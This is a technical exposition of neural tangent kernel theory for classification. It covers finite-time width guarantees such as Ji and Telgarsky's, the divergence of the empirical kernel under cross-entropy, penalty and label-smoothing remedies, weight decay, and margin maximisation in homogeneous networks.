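The linearised model can show how far from initialisation the approximation would have to stay accurate. Under gradient descent on separable data, the displacement w has length about ‖ŵ‖ log t. Under Adam with negligible ε, it can grow much faster, in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. The curvature bound that keeps the kernel nearly constant covers only a ball of fixed radius around the initial parameters, and both displacements eventually leave any such ball. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues avoids this problem for gradient flow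 by fixing the training time before taking the width to infinity.

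## Proofs for a limited training time

If cross-entropy training stops at a set time, or once the loss reaches a target, a wide enough network can stay close to its linearised model until then. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not give the required width, but later theorems do. Here m is the width and n is the number of training examples.

### General losses over a fixed time

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiply the output of any smooth model h(w) by a scale α and train αh by gradient flow. They divide the loss by α² so that the speed at which the outputs move does not depend on α. When α is large, a small movement of the parameters changes the output a lot, so the model can fit the data while it is still nearly linear in w. A wide two-layer network in the NTK parametrisation is a special case with α = √m.

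Suppose h is zero at initialisation and fix a training time T. Up to time T, the parameters move by at most order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearised model's outputs. The loss needs a Lipschitz gradient but does not have to be convex, so the theorem covers cross-entropy with any number of classes.

The weakness of these proofs is that their constants depend exponentially on T, because a gap between the network and its linearised model changes the error signal, which can widen the gap further. Under cross-entropy the loss falls only like 1/t, so reaching a loss of ε takes time of order 1/ε, and the theorem guarantees that the network stays close to its linearised model only at widths exponential in 1/ε. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues replace the exponential with the square of the training time.

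They also prove closeness for all time, provided that the linearised model can fit any outputs on the training set and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. Squared loss is strongly convex, but logistic loss is not. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, and this goes to zero as the model becomes confident. When the loss is about ε, the curvature is also about ε, so a proof that relied on it would require a width that grows as a power of 1/ε.

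### The theorem of Ji and Telgarsky

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, avoid both problems by replacing strong convexity with an assumption about the data. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, σ(z) = max(0, z):

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ σ(wₛ·x).

The output weights aₛ are random signs that stay fixed. The hidden weights wₛ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent trains them to minimize the average logistic loss. The inputs have norm 1 and the labels are ±1. Each unit contributes aₛx/√m to the gradient of the network's output at x if it is active there (wₛ·x > 0), and zero otherwise.

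The assumption is that the NTK separates the data with a margin γ > 0. Precisely, some function v assigns to every possible initial weight z a vector v(z) of length at most 1 such that, for every training example,

yᵢ E[v(z)·xᵢ 1{z·xᵢ > 0}] ≥ γ, with z a standard Gaussian vector.

If every unit moves in the direction aₛv(wₛ), the linearised output on every example moves towards the correct label by at least about γ per unit of distance the whole weight matrix travels. The margin cannot exceed 1/2, because each input activates only half of the possible units.

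Given a target loss ε and a failure probability δ, let

λ = (4/γ)(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) and M = 4096λ²/γ⁶.

Then for any width m ≥ M and any constant step size η ≤ 1, with probability at least 1 − 3δ over the initialisation:

- the training loss, averaged over the first T = 2λ²/(ηε) steps (rounded up), is at most ε;
- during those steps, no hidden unit's weight vector moves by more than 4λ/(γ√m).

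The required width depends on the number of examples, the failure probability and the target loss only through logarithms, hence "polylogarithmic" in the title. The theorem allows finite step sizes, so it does not need gradient flow.

### Why logarithmic growth is enough

The proof compares the weights Wₜ with a reference point W̄ = W₀ + λU, where U is the matrix with rows aₛv(wₛ)/√m at the initial weights. U has norm at most 1, so W̄ is within λ of W₀. Because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, a logit of about ln(1/ε) is enough for a loss of ε, so λ only has to be of order ln(1/ε)/γ. Let Cₜ be the average training loss at step t and Qₜ the average size of the error signal, which is never larger than Cₜ.

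1. Suppose that no unit has yet moved by more than 4λ/(γ√m). A unit's gradient changes only if the unit switches between active and inactive on some input, and only units that started close to the boundary can switch. When m ≥ M, at most a fraction γ²/8 of the units switch on any training input. The current gradients therefore still separate the data along U, with a margin of at least 3γ/4, and the model linearised at Wₜ has a loss of at most ε/4 at W̄.
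2. Convexity of the loss then gives ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² ≤ ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − η(Cₜ − ε/2). Any step taken while the loss exceeds ε/2 brings the weights closer to W̄. Summing over T steps bounds the average loss by λ²/(ηT) + ε/2, which is ε for the stated T. The same sum shows that the weights are never farther than √2·λ from W̄.
3. Each step moves the weights along U by at least (3γ/4)ηQₜ, because of the margin in step 1. By step 2, the total movement along U is at most (1 + √2)λ. Together, these imply that η ΣQₜ is at most 4λ/γ.
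4. A single unit's gradient has length at most Qₜ/√m, so no unit moves by more than 4λ/(γ√m). This is what step 1 assumed, and so the assumption never fails during the first T steps.

The sum of the error signals diverges over unlimited time, but here it only has to be small up to step T. It is of order ln(1/ε)/γ², although the number of steps is of order 1/ε. According to Ji and Telgarsky, earlier proofs bounded the sum of the Qₜ by √t times the square root of the sum of their squares, and the factor √t introduced a power of 1/ε into the required width.

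The width required by the proof grows like γ⁻⁸. Units that switch can change the output at W̄ by up to 4λ/γ times their fraction, while the useful signal there is only about λγ, so the fraction must be at most of order γ². This fraction is roughly proportional to the distance that each unit moves, and requiring 4λ/(γ√m) ≤ γ²/16 gives m ≥ 4096λ²/γ⁶. Since λ contains a factor 1/γ, the total power is γ⁻⁸.

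### The width in numbers

With 1,000 training examples, δ = 0.1, a target loss of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, λ is about 424 and the theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁴ hidden units. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time, with η = 1.

| Setting | Width M | Steps T |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁷ |
| n = 1,000,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁷ |
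| ε = 0.0001 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁹ |
| γ = 0.05 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| γ = 0.5 (the largest possible) | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |

The required width is polylogarithmic in n, δ and ε but depends severely on the margin. A thousand times more data raises it by only a quarter, while halving the margin multiplies it by 256. Even the easiest possible dataset requires almost two billion hidden units.

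At the width in the first row, each unit's weight vector moves by at most γ²/16, or about 0.0006, while its initial length is about the square root of the input dimension. Over the 36 million steps, the average error signals Qₜ sum to at most about 17,000. Without the logarithmic bound, we would know only that each Qₜ is at most 1, and keeping the units within the same distance would take a width of about 3 × 10²¹, growing like 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

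### New data and stochastic gradient descent

For test error, Ji and Telgarsky assume that the margin holds for almost every example that the data distribution can produce. At the step with the lowest training loss among the first T, the probability of misclassifying a new example is then, with probability 1 − 4δ, at most

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The width m does not appear in the bound, even though a wider network has more parameters. Networks whose units have each moved by at most ρ can fit random signs on n points only to a degree ρ√(m/n), and ρ shrinks like 1/√m, so the width cancels. For the first row of the table, however, the middle term is about 536, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability is never more than 1. The term falls below 1 only with about 420 million examples.

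Stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step has a guarantee that requires fewer examples. At a similar width, the test error averaged over the steps is at most ε after about 1/(γ²ε) examples, ignoring logarithms, while the full-batch theorem needs about 1/(γ⁴ε²). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these are 10⁴ and 10⁸ before constants. The guarantee is better because the network has not yet trained on the example it receives. Its error signal on that example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average error signal on new data, and the proof needs no separate bound on how much the network can overfit.

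### The margin and the smallest eigenvalue

Proofs for squared loss usually assume that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel on the training inputs is positive. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a recent example, with a proof fully checked in the proof assistant Lean. For a two-layer tanh network under gradient flow, λ₀ > 0 is the only condition on the data, and the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/2). Squared loss requires this condition because the error must shrink along every eigenvector, whereas logistic loss only requires every output to have the correct sign and keep growing.

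Assuming a positive margin is therefore weaker than assuming λ₀ > 0. Let γ₁ be the largest margin that a classifier of norm 1 can reach with the infinite-width kernel, which is 1/‖ŵ‖ for the max-margin solution ŵ. Then γ₁ is at least √(λ₀/n), so a positive λ₀ implies a positive margin for every possible labelling. The converse does not hold, because the margin assumption concerns only the actual labels. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki, 2019) introduced the assumption for this reason. The difference grows with n, since λ₀ tends to zero while the margin stays above a fixed value if the data distribution has a positive margin.

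The γ in the theorem lies between γ₁² and γ₁, because v(z) must be bounded for each z and not only on average. Ji and Telgarsky use this to show that some positive γ exists for any labels, as long as no two inputs are parallel. But if inputs are at least a distance θ from each other and from each other's negatives, the guaranteed value of γ is only θ/(100n³), and putting that into M gives a width of order n²⁴.

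The bound requires a much larger width when the labels are random and so unrelated to the inputs. With probability 0.9 over the labels, γ₁ is at most 1/√(20n). For n = 1,000, γ is then at most 0.007, and M is at least 10²⁴. The required width grows at least like n⁴, so the bound is polylogarithmic in n only for labels that the kernel can separate easily.

Some structured tasks have larger margins. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2. In the noisy 2-XOR problem, the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. No linear classifier solves it, but γ is at least 1/(60d). The distribution contains 2ᵈ points, so this bound is of order 1/ln n even when the training set includes all of them. The implied width M is still huge, about 3 × 10³¹ for d = 20, n = 1,000 and the same δ and ε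 as before.

### Earlier and later widths

Before 2019, guarantees for classification needed widths that were large powers of 1/ε. Nitanda and colleagues compare results for two-layer networks, treating the margin, or the quantity that replaces it, as a constant. Their comparison includes results by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), who assumed a smooth target function, and by Cao and Gu (2019), who assumed that an infinitely wide ReLU network separates the data.

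| Work | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang | ε⁻¹⁰ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² |
| Cao and Gu, gradient descent | ε⁻¹⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² |
| Nitanda and colleagues, NTK scaling | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | polylogarithmic | ε⁻² | ε⁻¹ |

(Logarithms and constants left out; ε is the test error.)

For ε = 0.01, the first two widths are 10²⁰ and 10²⁸, ignoring constants. The ε⁻² width of Nitanda and colleagues is not comparable with 7 × 10¹⁴, although it looks smaller, because its constant also contains the margin. For deep ReLU networks, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, and then Zou, Cao and colleagues, had proved that the training loss converges at widths polynomial in n. Theorems for squared loss that rely on λ₀ needed widths between n⁴ and n⁷.

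Later work has mainly improved the dependence on the margin and the test error. The largest reduction in width is due to Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*. They replace ReLU with smooth activations, and then the training loss F satisfies

smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(w) ≥ −(c/√m) F(w),

where c depends on the activation and the size of the inputs. The loss surface may curve downwards, but only in proportion to the loss itself, so it becomes closer to convex as training succeeds. This property takes the place of strong convexity. Gradient descent then behaves as it does in linear logistic regression, provided that √m exceeds a multiple of the squared distance to some set of weights with a loss below 1/T. Under the margin assumption, that distance is of order ln(T)/γ, and the required width is of order ln⁴(T)/γ⁴.

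For a margin γ = 0.1, a training loss of 0.01 and the softplus activation ln(1 + eᵘ), the explicit constants give a width of about 3 × 10¹¹ hidden units if the initial outputs are at most 1 in absolute value. This is over a thousand times fewer than Ji and Telgarsky's theorem requires at the same margin. In the same argument, if the loss has a tail like u⁻ᵝ, the logit must reach order T^(1/β) for the loss to fall to 1/T, so the width grows like T^(4/β) instead of a power of ln T.

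The test bound improved from 1/√n to 1/n at the same time. Taheri and Thrampoulidis bound how much the trained weights change when one example is left out, and obtain an expected test loss of about 1/(γ²n) after about n steps. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for ReLU at polylogarithmic width, with high probability and not only in expectation.

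Deep networks are harder to analyze because a change in one layer affects all the later ones. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) covers smooth activations and L hidden layers. The required width grows like γ^−(6L+4), which is 10²² for three hidden layers and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the dependence on depth polynomial.

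| Work | Network | Width | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU | γ⁻⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | two-layer smooth | γ⁻⁴ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Lei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | γ⁻⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep smooth | γ^−(6L+4) | e^O(L)/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU | L¹⁶γ⁻⁸ (training), n³dL¹⁶γ⁻⁸ (test) | L⁶/(γ²n) |

(Logarithms left out. The first bound is on the error rate, the others on the logistic loss.)

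In the paper by Li and colleagues, the width L¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough only for the training loss, although the summary table lists no other. Their theorem on new data requires a width larger by a factor of n³d, where d is the input dimension, and they leave open whether a polylogarithmic width would be enough. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives guarantees of the same type for networks that learn their activation functions, with rates of about 1/T and 1/n at polylogarithmic width.

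### What the guarantees leave out

All of these widths are sufficient, but nothing suggests that they are necessary. Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with only 128 hidden units on noisy 2-XOR data and measured a test error of about 0.15d²/n, the rate their theorem predicts. For d = 6, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula for M with γ = 1/(60d) gives more than 10²⁷ units. The experiment shows that the predicted rate holds far outside the theorem's conditions, but not that the small networks stayed in the kernel regime. Some of the excess width comes from the proof techniques. Zhu found that a sharper variance estimate in one step of the squared-loss proof reduced the width needed for that step by a factor of 36 to 121 in two small numerical settings.

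Any argument that starts from the gradient features at initialisation needs a width that depends on the margin. For noisy 2-XOR with d ≥ 20, Ji and Telgarsky show that if the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability 1/2 these features cannot separate even four suitably chosen points. This lower bound grows only like γ^(−1/2), far more slowly than γ⁻⁸.

A tight width bound would still describe only what a kernel can learn. On noisy 2-XOR, any classifier based on the NTK needs about d² examples, and the margin theory matches this number. Taheri and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with quadratic activation, constant width and a very large step size learns the d-dimensional XOR problem from about d examples in about log d steps. Its weights move far from their initial values, and the finite-time theorems exclude such movement by design.

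The theorems with explicit widths also cover only binary classification, and most of them keep the output weights fixed. They bound the loss but do not identify which classifier the network learns, so they do not show whether it has the same max-margin direction as its linearised model.

Finally, each guarantee ends at a particular step. Solving m = M for ε gives

ln(4/ε) = γ⁴√m/256 − √(2 ln(4n/δ)),

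so the smallest loss that the theorem covers falls exponentially with √m, and the number of steps it covers grows at about the same rate. Making the network in the first example four times wider lowers the attainable loss from 0.01 to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. At any finite width, however, the covered training time is finite too.

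## Proofs for unlimited training time

A wide enough network trained on squared loss stays close to its linearised model however long it trains. With cross-entropy and one-hot labels, this is false at every finite width. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the empirical NTK eventually departs from its infinite-width limit by at least a fixed amount that does not shrink as the network widens.

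### Why the kernel has to move

The theorem concerns fully connected ReLU networks with biases in the NTK parametrisation, and a similar class of residual networks. All hidden layers have width m, and gradient flow trains every parameter on the logistic loss, summed over n examples. Let K be the limiting NTK, λ₀ its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs, and Kₜ the empirical NTK at time t. For any initial parameters there are two inputs x and x′ with

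sup over t ≥ 0 of |Kₜ(x, x′) − K(x, x′)| ≥ λ₀/(2n²).

The theorem is informative only if λ₀ > 0. Jacot and colleagues had proved that λ₀ > 0 for inputs on a sphere, and Yu and colleagues extend the result to any finite set of distinct inputs. A layer with biases acts on the vector (x, 1), and no two of these vectors are parallel. After normalisation, the first layer's kernel is a power series in their inner products, with infinitely many positive coefficients. Inner products between different inputs are below 1 in absolute value, so the matrix of high powers of the inner products approaches the identity, which is positive definite. Further layers keep the kernel positive definite. The proof does not use the labels, so the theorem also covers random ones.

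The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Kₜ stays within λ₀/(2n²) of K on every pair of training inputs, for all time.

1. The kernel matrix has n² entries, so it differs from its limit by at most λ₀/2 in norm. Its smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above λ₀/2.
2. Let uᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example i. The training loss C then satisfies C′ ≤ −(λ₀/2)‖u‖². It keeps falling at a rate bounded away from zero unless every uᵢ goes to zero, so C goes to zero.
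3. The logistic loss has no finite minimiser, so every training logit goes to infinity.
4. The logit is a sum Σⱼ Wⱼαⱼ(x) over the m units of the last hidden layer, where αⱼ is the unit's activation and Wⱼ its output weight. A finite sum can only diverge if, for some unit, αⱼ or Wⱼ is unbounded.
5. Both quantities enter the kernel. The gradients with respect to the output weights contribute Σⱼ αⱼ² to Kₜ(x, x), and the gradients with respect to the last layer's biases contribute (2/m) Σⱼ Wⱼ² over the active units. Kₜ(x, x) is therefore unbounded, which contradicts the assumption.

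Step 5 needs trainable output weights and biases. Ji and Telgarsky's two-layer network has neither, so its kernel entries never exceed 1 for inputs of length 1, although they can change as units switch on and off.

### How large the departure is, and how late

The guaranteed departure, λ₀/(2n²), is small. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is at most its average diagonal entry, so the departure is at most 1/(2n²) of that average. That limit is 1.4% for six training points and about one part in seven billion for 60,000. A change of that size would hardly matter for predictions.

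The argument proves more than the stated bound. In step 1, the norm of the difference is at most n times its largest entry, which improves the bound to λ₀/n. More importantly, steps 2 to 5 only require the smallest eigenvalue of Kₜ to stay above some positive constant. So at any finite width, either that eigenvalue comes arbitrarily close to zero or the kernel grows without bound. If the training loss goes to zero, the kernel must grow without bound.

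Yu and colleagues do not say when any of this happens, and they leave open whether the kernel really tends to infinity. Their proof does imply a latest time for the departure. The two contributions in step 5 together give

Kₜ(x, x) ≥ √(8/m) · |fₜ(x)|,

and step 2 makes each logit grow at least roughly like ln(λ₀t/2n). The kernel must therefore have left its limit by a time of order

(2n/λ₀) · exp(√(m/8) · K(x, x)).

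The time limit grows exponentially with √m, where m is the width. For m = 2,000 and K(x, x) = 5, the exponential factor is about 10³⁴. The training time that Ji and Telgarsky's guarantee covers for their own network also grows exponentially with √m.

In real networks, the kernel moves much sooner. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points on a circle, with alternating labels, for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The logits grew at all six points and the kernel changed markedly. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5, and the kernel values at three selected points kept drifting. They compared several widths (200, 1,000 and 2,000) only at initialisation, where the kernel stabilised as the width grew. The experiments therefore show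 that the kernel moves at ordinary widths, but they don't measure how much a wider network would delay this.

### The order of limits

Write D(m, T) for the largest change in the kernel up to time T in a network of width m. There are now two theorems about D that look contradictory:

- For any fixed T, D(m, T) goes to zero as m goes to infinity (Jacot and colleagues).
- For any fixed m, D(m, T) exceeds a positive constant that does not depend on m once T is large enough (Yu and colleagues).

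For any fixed training time, the kernel of a wide enough network stays close to its initial value, but at any fixed width it eventually departs, because the time of departure gets later as the network gets wider. Suppose, for example, that the kernel's departure D were ln T/√m after training time T at width m. At a width of one million, D would be 0.014 after a million units of time and would reach 1 only at T = e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. If width and time grow together, D still vanishes as long as ln T grows more slowly than √m.

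The near-linearity result of Liu and colleagues has the same structure, because it requires fixing the radius of the ball before the width goes to infinity. A single radius is enough for squared loss, but with one-hot cross-entropy the parameters eventually leave any fixed ball.

Yu and colleagues conclude that "NTK theory is not applicable in this context". They are right that the strongest kernel result for regression, a single approximation that holds at all times, does not carry over to classification. But their conclusion is too strong as a general claim about classification. Their paper notes that wide networks stay close to the kernel early in training, and their proof does not contradict theorems that fix the training time or the target loss. A practical run has finite width and a finite number of steps, so neither the infinite-width limit nor the infinite-time limit describes it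 exactly, and the constants in the known bounds are too loose to determine which is closer.

The order of the two limits also affects what the network finally learns. If width goes to infinity first, training is kernel logistic regression at every time, and the predictor's direction then tends to the max-margin classifier of the initial kernel. If time goes to infinity first, the network's linearisation stops being accurate, and training solves a different margin problem.

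### Keeping the optimum finite

The divergence proof depends on the logits having no finite optimum. Plenk and colleagues give the logits a finite optimum in two ways and recover an approximation that holds for all training time. Below, n is the width and N is the number of training examples.

One way is to add a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters, so that gradient flow minimises

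C(f_θ(X)) + ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², with β > 0.

The other is to leave β at zero but give every class a positive target probability. Label smoothing does this by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. In either case, with high probability over the initialisation,

‖f(x; θₜ) − f_lin(x; θₜ^lin)‖ ≤ C₂ (log n)^c/√n for all inputs x in a bounded set and all t ≥ 0.

Here θₜ^lin are the parameters of the linearised model, trained on the same objective. The constant C₂ does not depend on the width, and c depends only on the architecture.

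#### Conditions on the loss

When β > 0, the loss must be convex in the outputs, and its gradient must be bounded wherever the loss is at most its initial value. Cross-entropy satisfies both conditions for any targets, including one-hot ones, because its error signal has norm at most √2 per example.

Without a penalty, the loss must have a positive definite second derivative, and there must be positive constants μ and K₂ such that, on the same set of outputs,

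2μ(C − inf C) ≤ ‖∇C‖² ≤ 2K₂(C − inf C).

For squared loss, both inequalities are equalities with μ = K₂ = 1, and the original all-time proof uses this identity. The lower inequality makes the loss fall exponentially, and the upper one makes the gradient fall with it, so the parameters travel a finite distance. One-hot cross-entropy violates the lower inequality near a good fit. With smoothed targets, the best logits are finite and the loss is curved there. For example, with target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the best difference between the logits is ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

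Adding the same number to all logits does not change the softmax, so ordinary cross-entropy is flat in that direction. Plenk and colleagues therefore fix the logit of one reference class at zero. Without a reference class or a penalty, their theorem covers only the centred logits (the logits minus their mean), which are enough to determine the predicted probabilities.

#### Why the penalty works

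Let G be the gradient of the penalised objective with respect to the parameters. Under gradient flow, ‖G‖ shrinks at a rate set by the objective's second derivative, which has three parts:

- the curvature of the network weighted by the error signal, which is of order (log n)^c/√n;
- the curvature of the loss carried back to the parameters, which is never negative because the loss is convex;
- β times the identity.

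In a wide enough network the first part is smaller than β/2, so every eigenvalue of the sum is at least β/2. Then ‖G‖ falls at least as fast as exp(−ηβt/2), and the whole path has length at most 2‖G(0)‖/β. The error signal never vanishes under one-hot labels, but the pull towards θ₀ eventually balances it. This proof does not require λ₀ > 0.

Without a convex loss, the penalised objective can have a local minimum that is not global. Plenk and colleagues give an example with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is not convex in the logits. With one training point, β = 0.01 and an initial logit of 5.5, the objective has a local minimum at 0.98 and a global one at 5.24.

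The bounds are loose for small β. For one training point with kernel value 1, initial logit 0, a one-hot label and β = 0.01, the logit converges to 3.36, where the probability of the correct class is 0.966, and the parameters move a distance of 3.36. The proof only bounds this distance by 200. As β shrinks, the true distance in this example grows like ln(1/β), whereas the bound grows like 1/β and the constant C₂ like 1/β³.

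### What the trained network computes

At the end of training with the penalty, the linearised network at infinite width satisfies

f∞(x) = f₀(x) − (1/β) K(x, X)(s(f∞(X)) − p).

To use this formula, one first solves it at the training inputs, which gives one nonlinear equation per example and class. The values at any other input then follow directly. The solution also minimises

C(z) + ½β(z − f₀(X))ᵀK⁻¹(z − f₀(X))

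over the training outputs z, so training amounts to kernel logistic regression with a ridge penalty that pulls towards the random initial function. For squared loss the equation is linear and gives kernel ridge regression.

Each training example contributes to the prediction in proportion to its remaining error. With one-hot labels, some error always remains, so every example contributes, whereas in a max-margin classifier only the support vectors do.

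The formula also describes how predictions vary between random initialisations. At infinite width, the initial function f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process, so its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Drawing f₀ and solving the equation gives one sample of a trained network without any training. In a one-dimensional problem with three classes, Plenk and colleagues found that such samples closely matched an ensemble of trained networks.

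Each sample also has a Bayesian interpretation. If a function F has a Gaussian process prior with covariance K and mean τf₀, and the class probabilities are softmax(F/τ) with τ² = β, then the trained network is the most probable F given the data, divided by τ. A stronger penalty therefore corresponds to noisier labels. The ensemble's spread comes only from the random prior mean, so it is not the spread of a Bayesian posterior. If K is also the covariance of f₀, then in a Gaussian approximation the ensemble's variance is at most that of the Laplace approximation, a standard approximate posterior for such models.

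### The MNIST test

To check the theorem, Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST task with a four-layer network and tracked the kernel at three images. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing, it moved noticeably from its initial value before converging. With one-hot labels and β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide.

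The weaker result for label smoothing fits the theory, because the required width grows in inverse proportion to μ. The proof provides only

2μ = exp(−K₀/p_min),

where p_min is the smallest target probability and K₀ bounds the initial loss. For a single two-class example with an initial loss of ln 2, this is about 10⁻⁶ at p_min = 0.05 and 10⁻³⁰ at p_min = 0.01. K₀ also sums over all examples, so the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. It is pessimistic, since it allows for extreme logits that training may never reach. But weak smoothing is close to one-hot training in any case, and the logits still have to travel far before they stop.

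### Weight decay is a different penalty

Practitioners use weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and rarely penalise the distance from initialisation. The theorem does not cover weight decay. In the NTK parametrisation each initial weight has size about 1, so ‖θ₀‖ grows with the width. The weight-decay penalty ½λ‖θ‖² therefore pulls hard on the initial weights from the first step, whereas ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² has zero gradient at initialisation.

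Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, worked out the consequences at infinite width for networks that are homogeneous of degree L, such as ReLU networks with L layers and no biases. With gradient flow and the time unit η = 1,

K′ = −2(L − 1)λK,

f′ = −exp(−2(L − 1)λt) K(0)∇C − λLf.

The kernel keeps its shape but shrinks exponentially, because weight decay multiplies the weights by exp(−λt) and the kernel is homogeneous of degree 2(L − 1) in them. With four layers and λ = 0.01, it halves about every 12 units of time. The derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks that has been proved for polynomial activations and supported numerically for other common ones.

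For squared loss, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari prove that the function decays to zero on the training set when L ≥ 2. They expect the same for other common losses. For cross-entropy, it follows from the equation above, since the error signal is bounded and its prefactor vanishes. The network first learns roughly as a linearised model would, and after a time of order 1/λ its function starts to decay. In their experiments, the number of steps to the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ over a wide range, including for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. At finite width, the late decay is incomplete. A two-layer network of width 100,000 followed the predicted curve until after the training loss had reached its minimum, then deviated.

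When an infinitely wide network trains for a long time, the β penalty preserves the kernel, while ordinary weight decay destroys it. The guarantee for β > 0 shows how to make a classifier behave like a kernel method, but it is of little use for understanding classifiers that people train with ordinary weight decay.

### Two kernels for one network

Liu and colleagues found that a softmax output layer makes the kernel vary. This is compatible with the theorem of Plenk and colleagues because the two results concern kernels of different functions.

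Take two classes, with logit f and predicted probability q = φ(f), where φ is the logistic function. By the chain rule, the tangent kernel of q at an input x is

φ′(f(x))² K(x, x) = (q(1 − q))² K(x, x).

The kernel after softmax changes as the prediction q changes, even if the logit's kernel K is exactly constant. It falls by a factor of about 640 as q moves from 0.5 to 0.99. Neither label smoothing nor a penalty on the parameters prevents this. Plenk and colleagues confirmed on a small example that the kernel after softmax changes while the kernel before it stays fixed.

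One can therefore linearise the logits and then apply softmax, but one cannot linearise the probabilities. The divergence that Yu and colleagues proved is a separate problem. It affects the logit kernel itself and results from unlimited training on a loss without a finite minimum.

### Late training outside the kernel regime

Without a penalty or smoothing, the kernel approximation eventually fails, but some theorems still describe where training goes. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) also studies networks that are homogeneous of degree L, but it doesn't assume a large width or small parameter movement. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss and cross-entropy do, and the summed training loss must at some time fall below a threshold (ln 2 for these two losses) that guarantees that every example is classified correctly.

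Scaling up θ increases every margin without changing any predicted class, so the relevant quantity is the normalised margin

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ)/‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li prove that after the threshold a smoothed version of γ never decreases, and that the gap between the two versions vanishes. Every limit of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is, up to scaling, a first-order stationary point (a KKT point) of the problem

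minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for all i.

For L = 1 this is the max-margin problem that Soudry et al. found for linear models. For deeper networks the problem is not convex, so a stationary point need not have the largest possible margin. The direction of θ may not converge, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Their result for ReLU networks also requires gradient flow, because their finite-step version assumes a smooth network.

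The limit is still a kernel machine of a sort. At a stationary point, θ = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ) with aᵢ ≥ 0, and homogeneity gives θ · ∇f(x; θ) = L f(x; θ). Combining the two,

f(x; θ) = (1/L) Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ K_θ(x, xᵢ),

where K_θ is the empirical NTK at the final direction. The linearised model has the same form with the kernel at initialisation. The difference between the two is that training has shaped the final kernel.

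These results also give the divergence rate that Yu and colleagues leave open, at least for networks without biases. Lyu and Li show that ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/L) and that the loss falls like 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/L)). The gradient of f is homogeneous of degree L − 1, so on the training inputs K_θ(x, x) grows like ‖θ‖^(2L−2), and therefore like (log t)^(2−2/L). This is log t for two layers and (log t)^1.5 for four. Because a larger kernel speeds up learning, this growth also explains the extra logarithmic factor in the loss.

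The normalised margin grows so slowly that its growth is hard to see in an ordinary run. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST using SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.01, the margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and was still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

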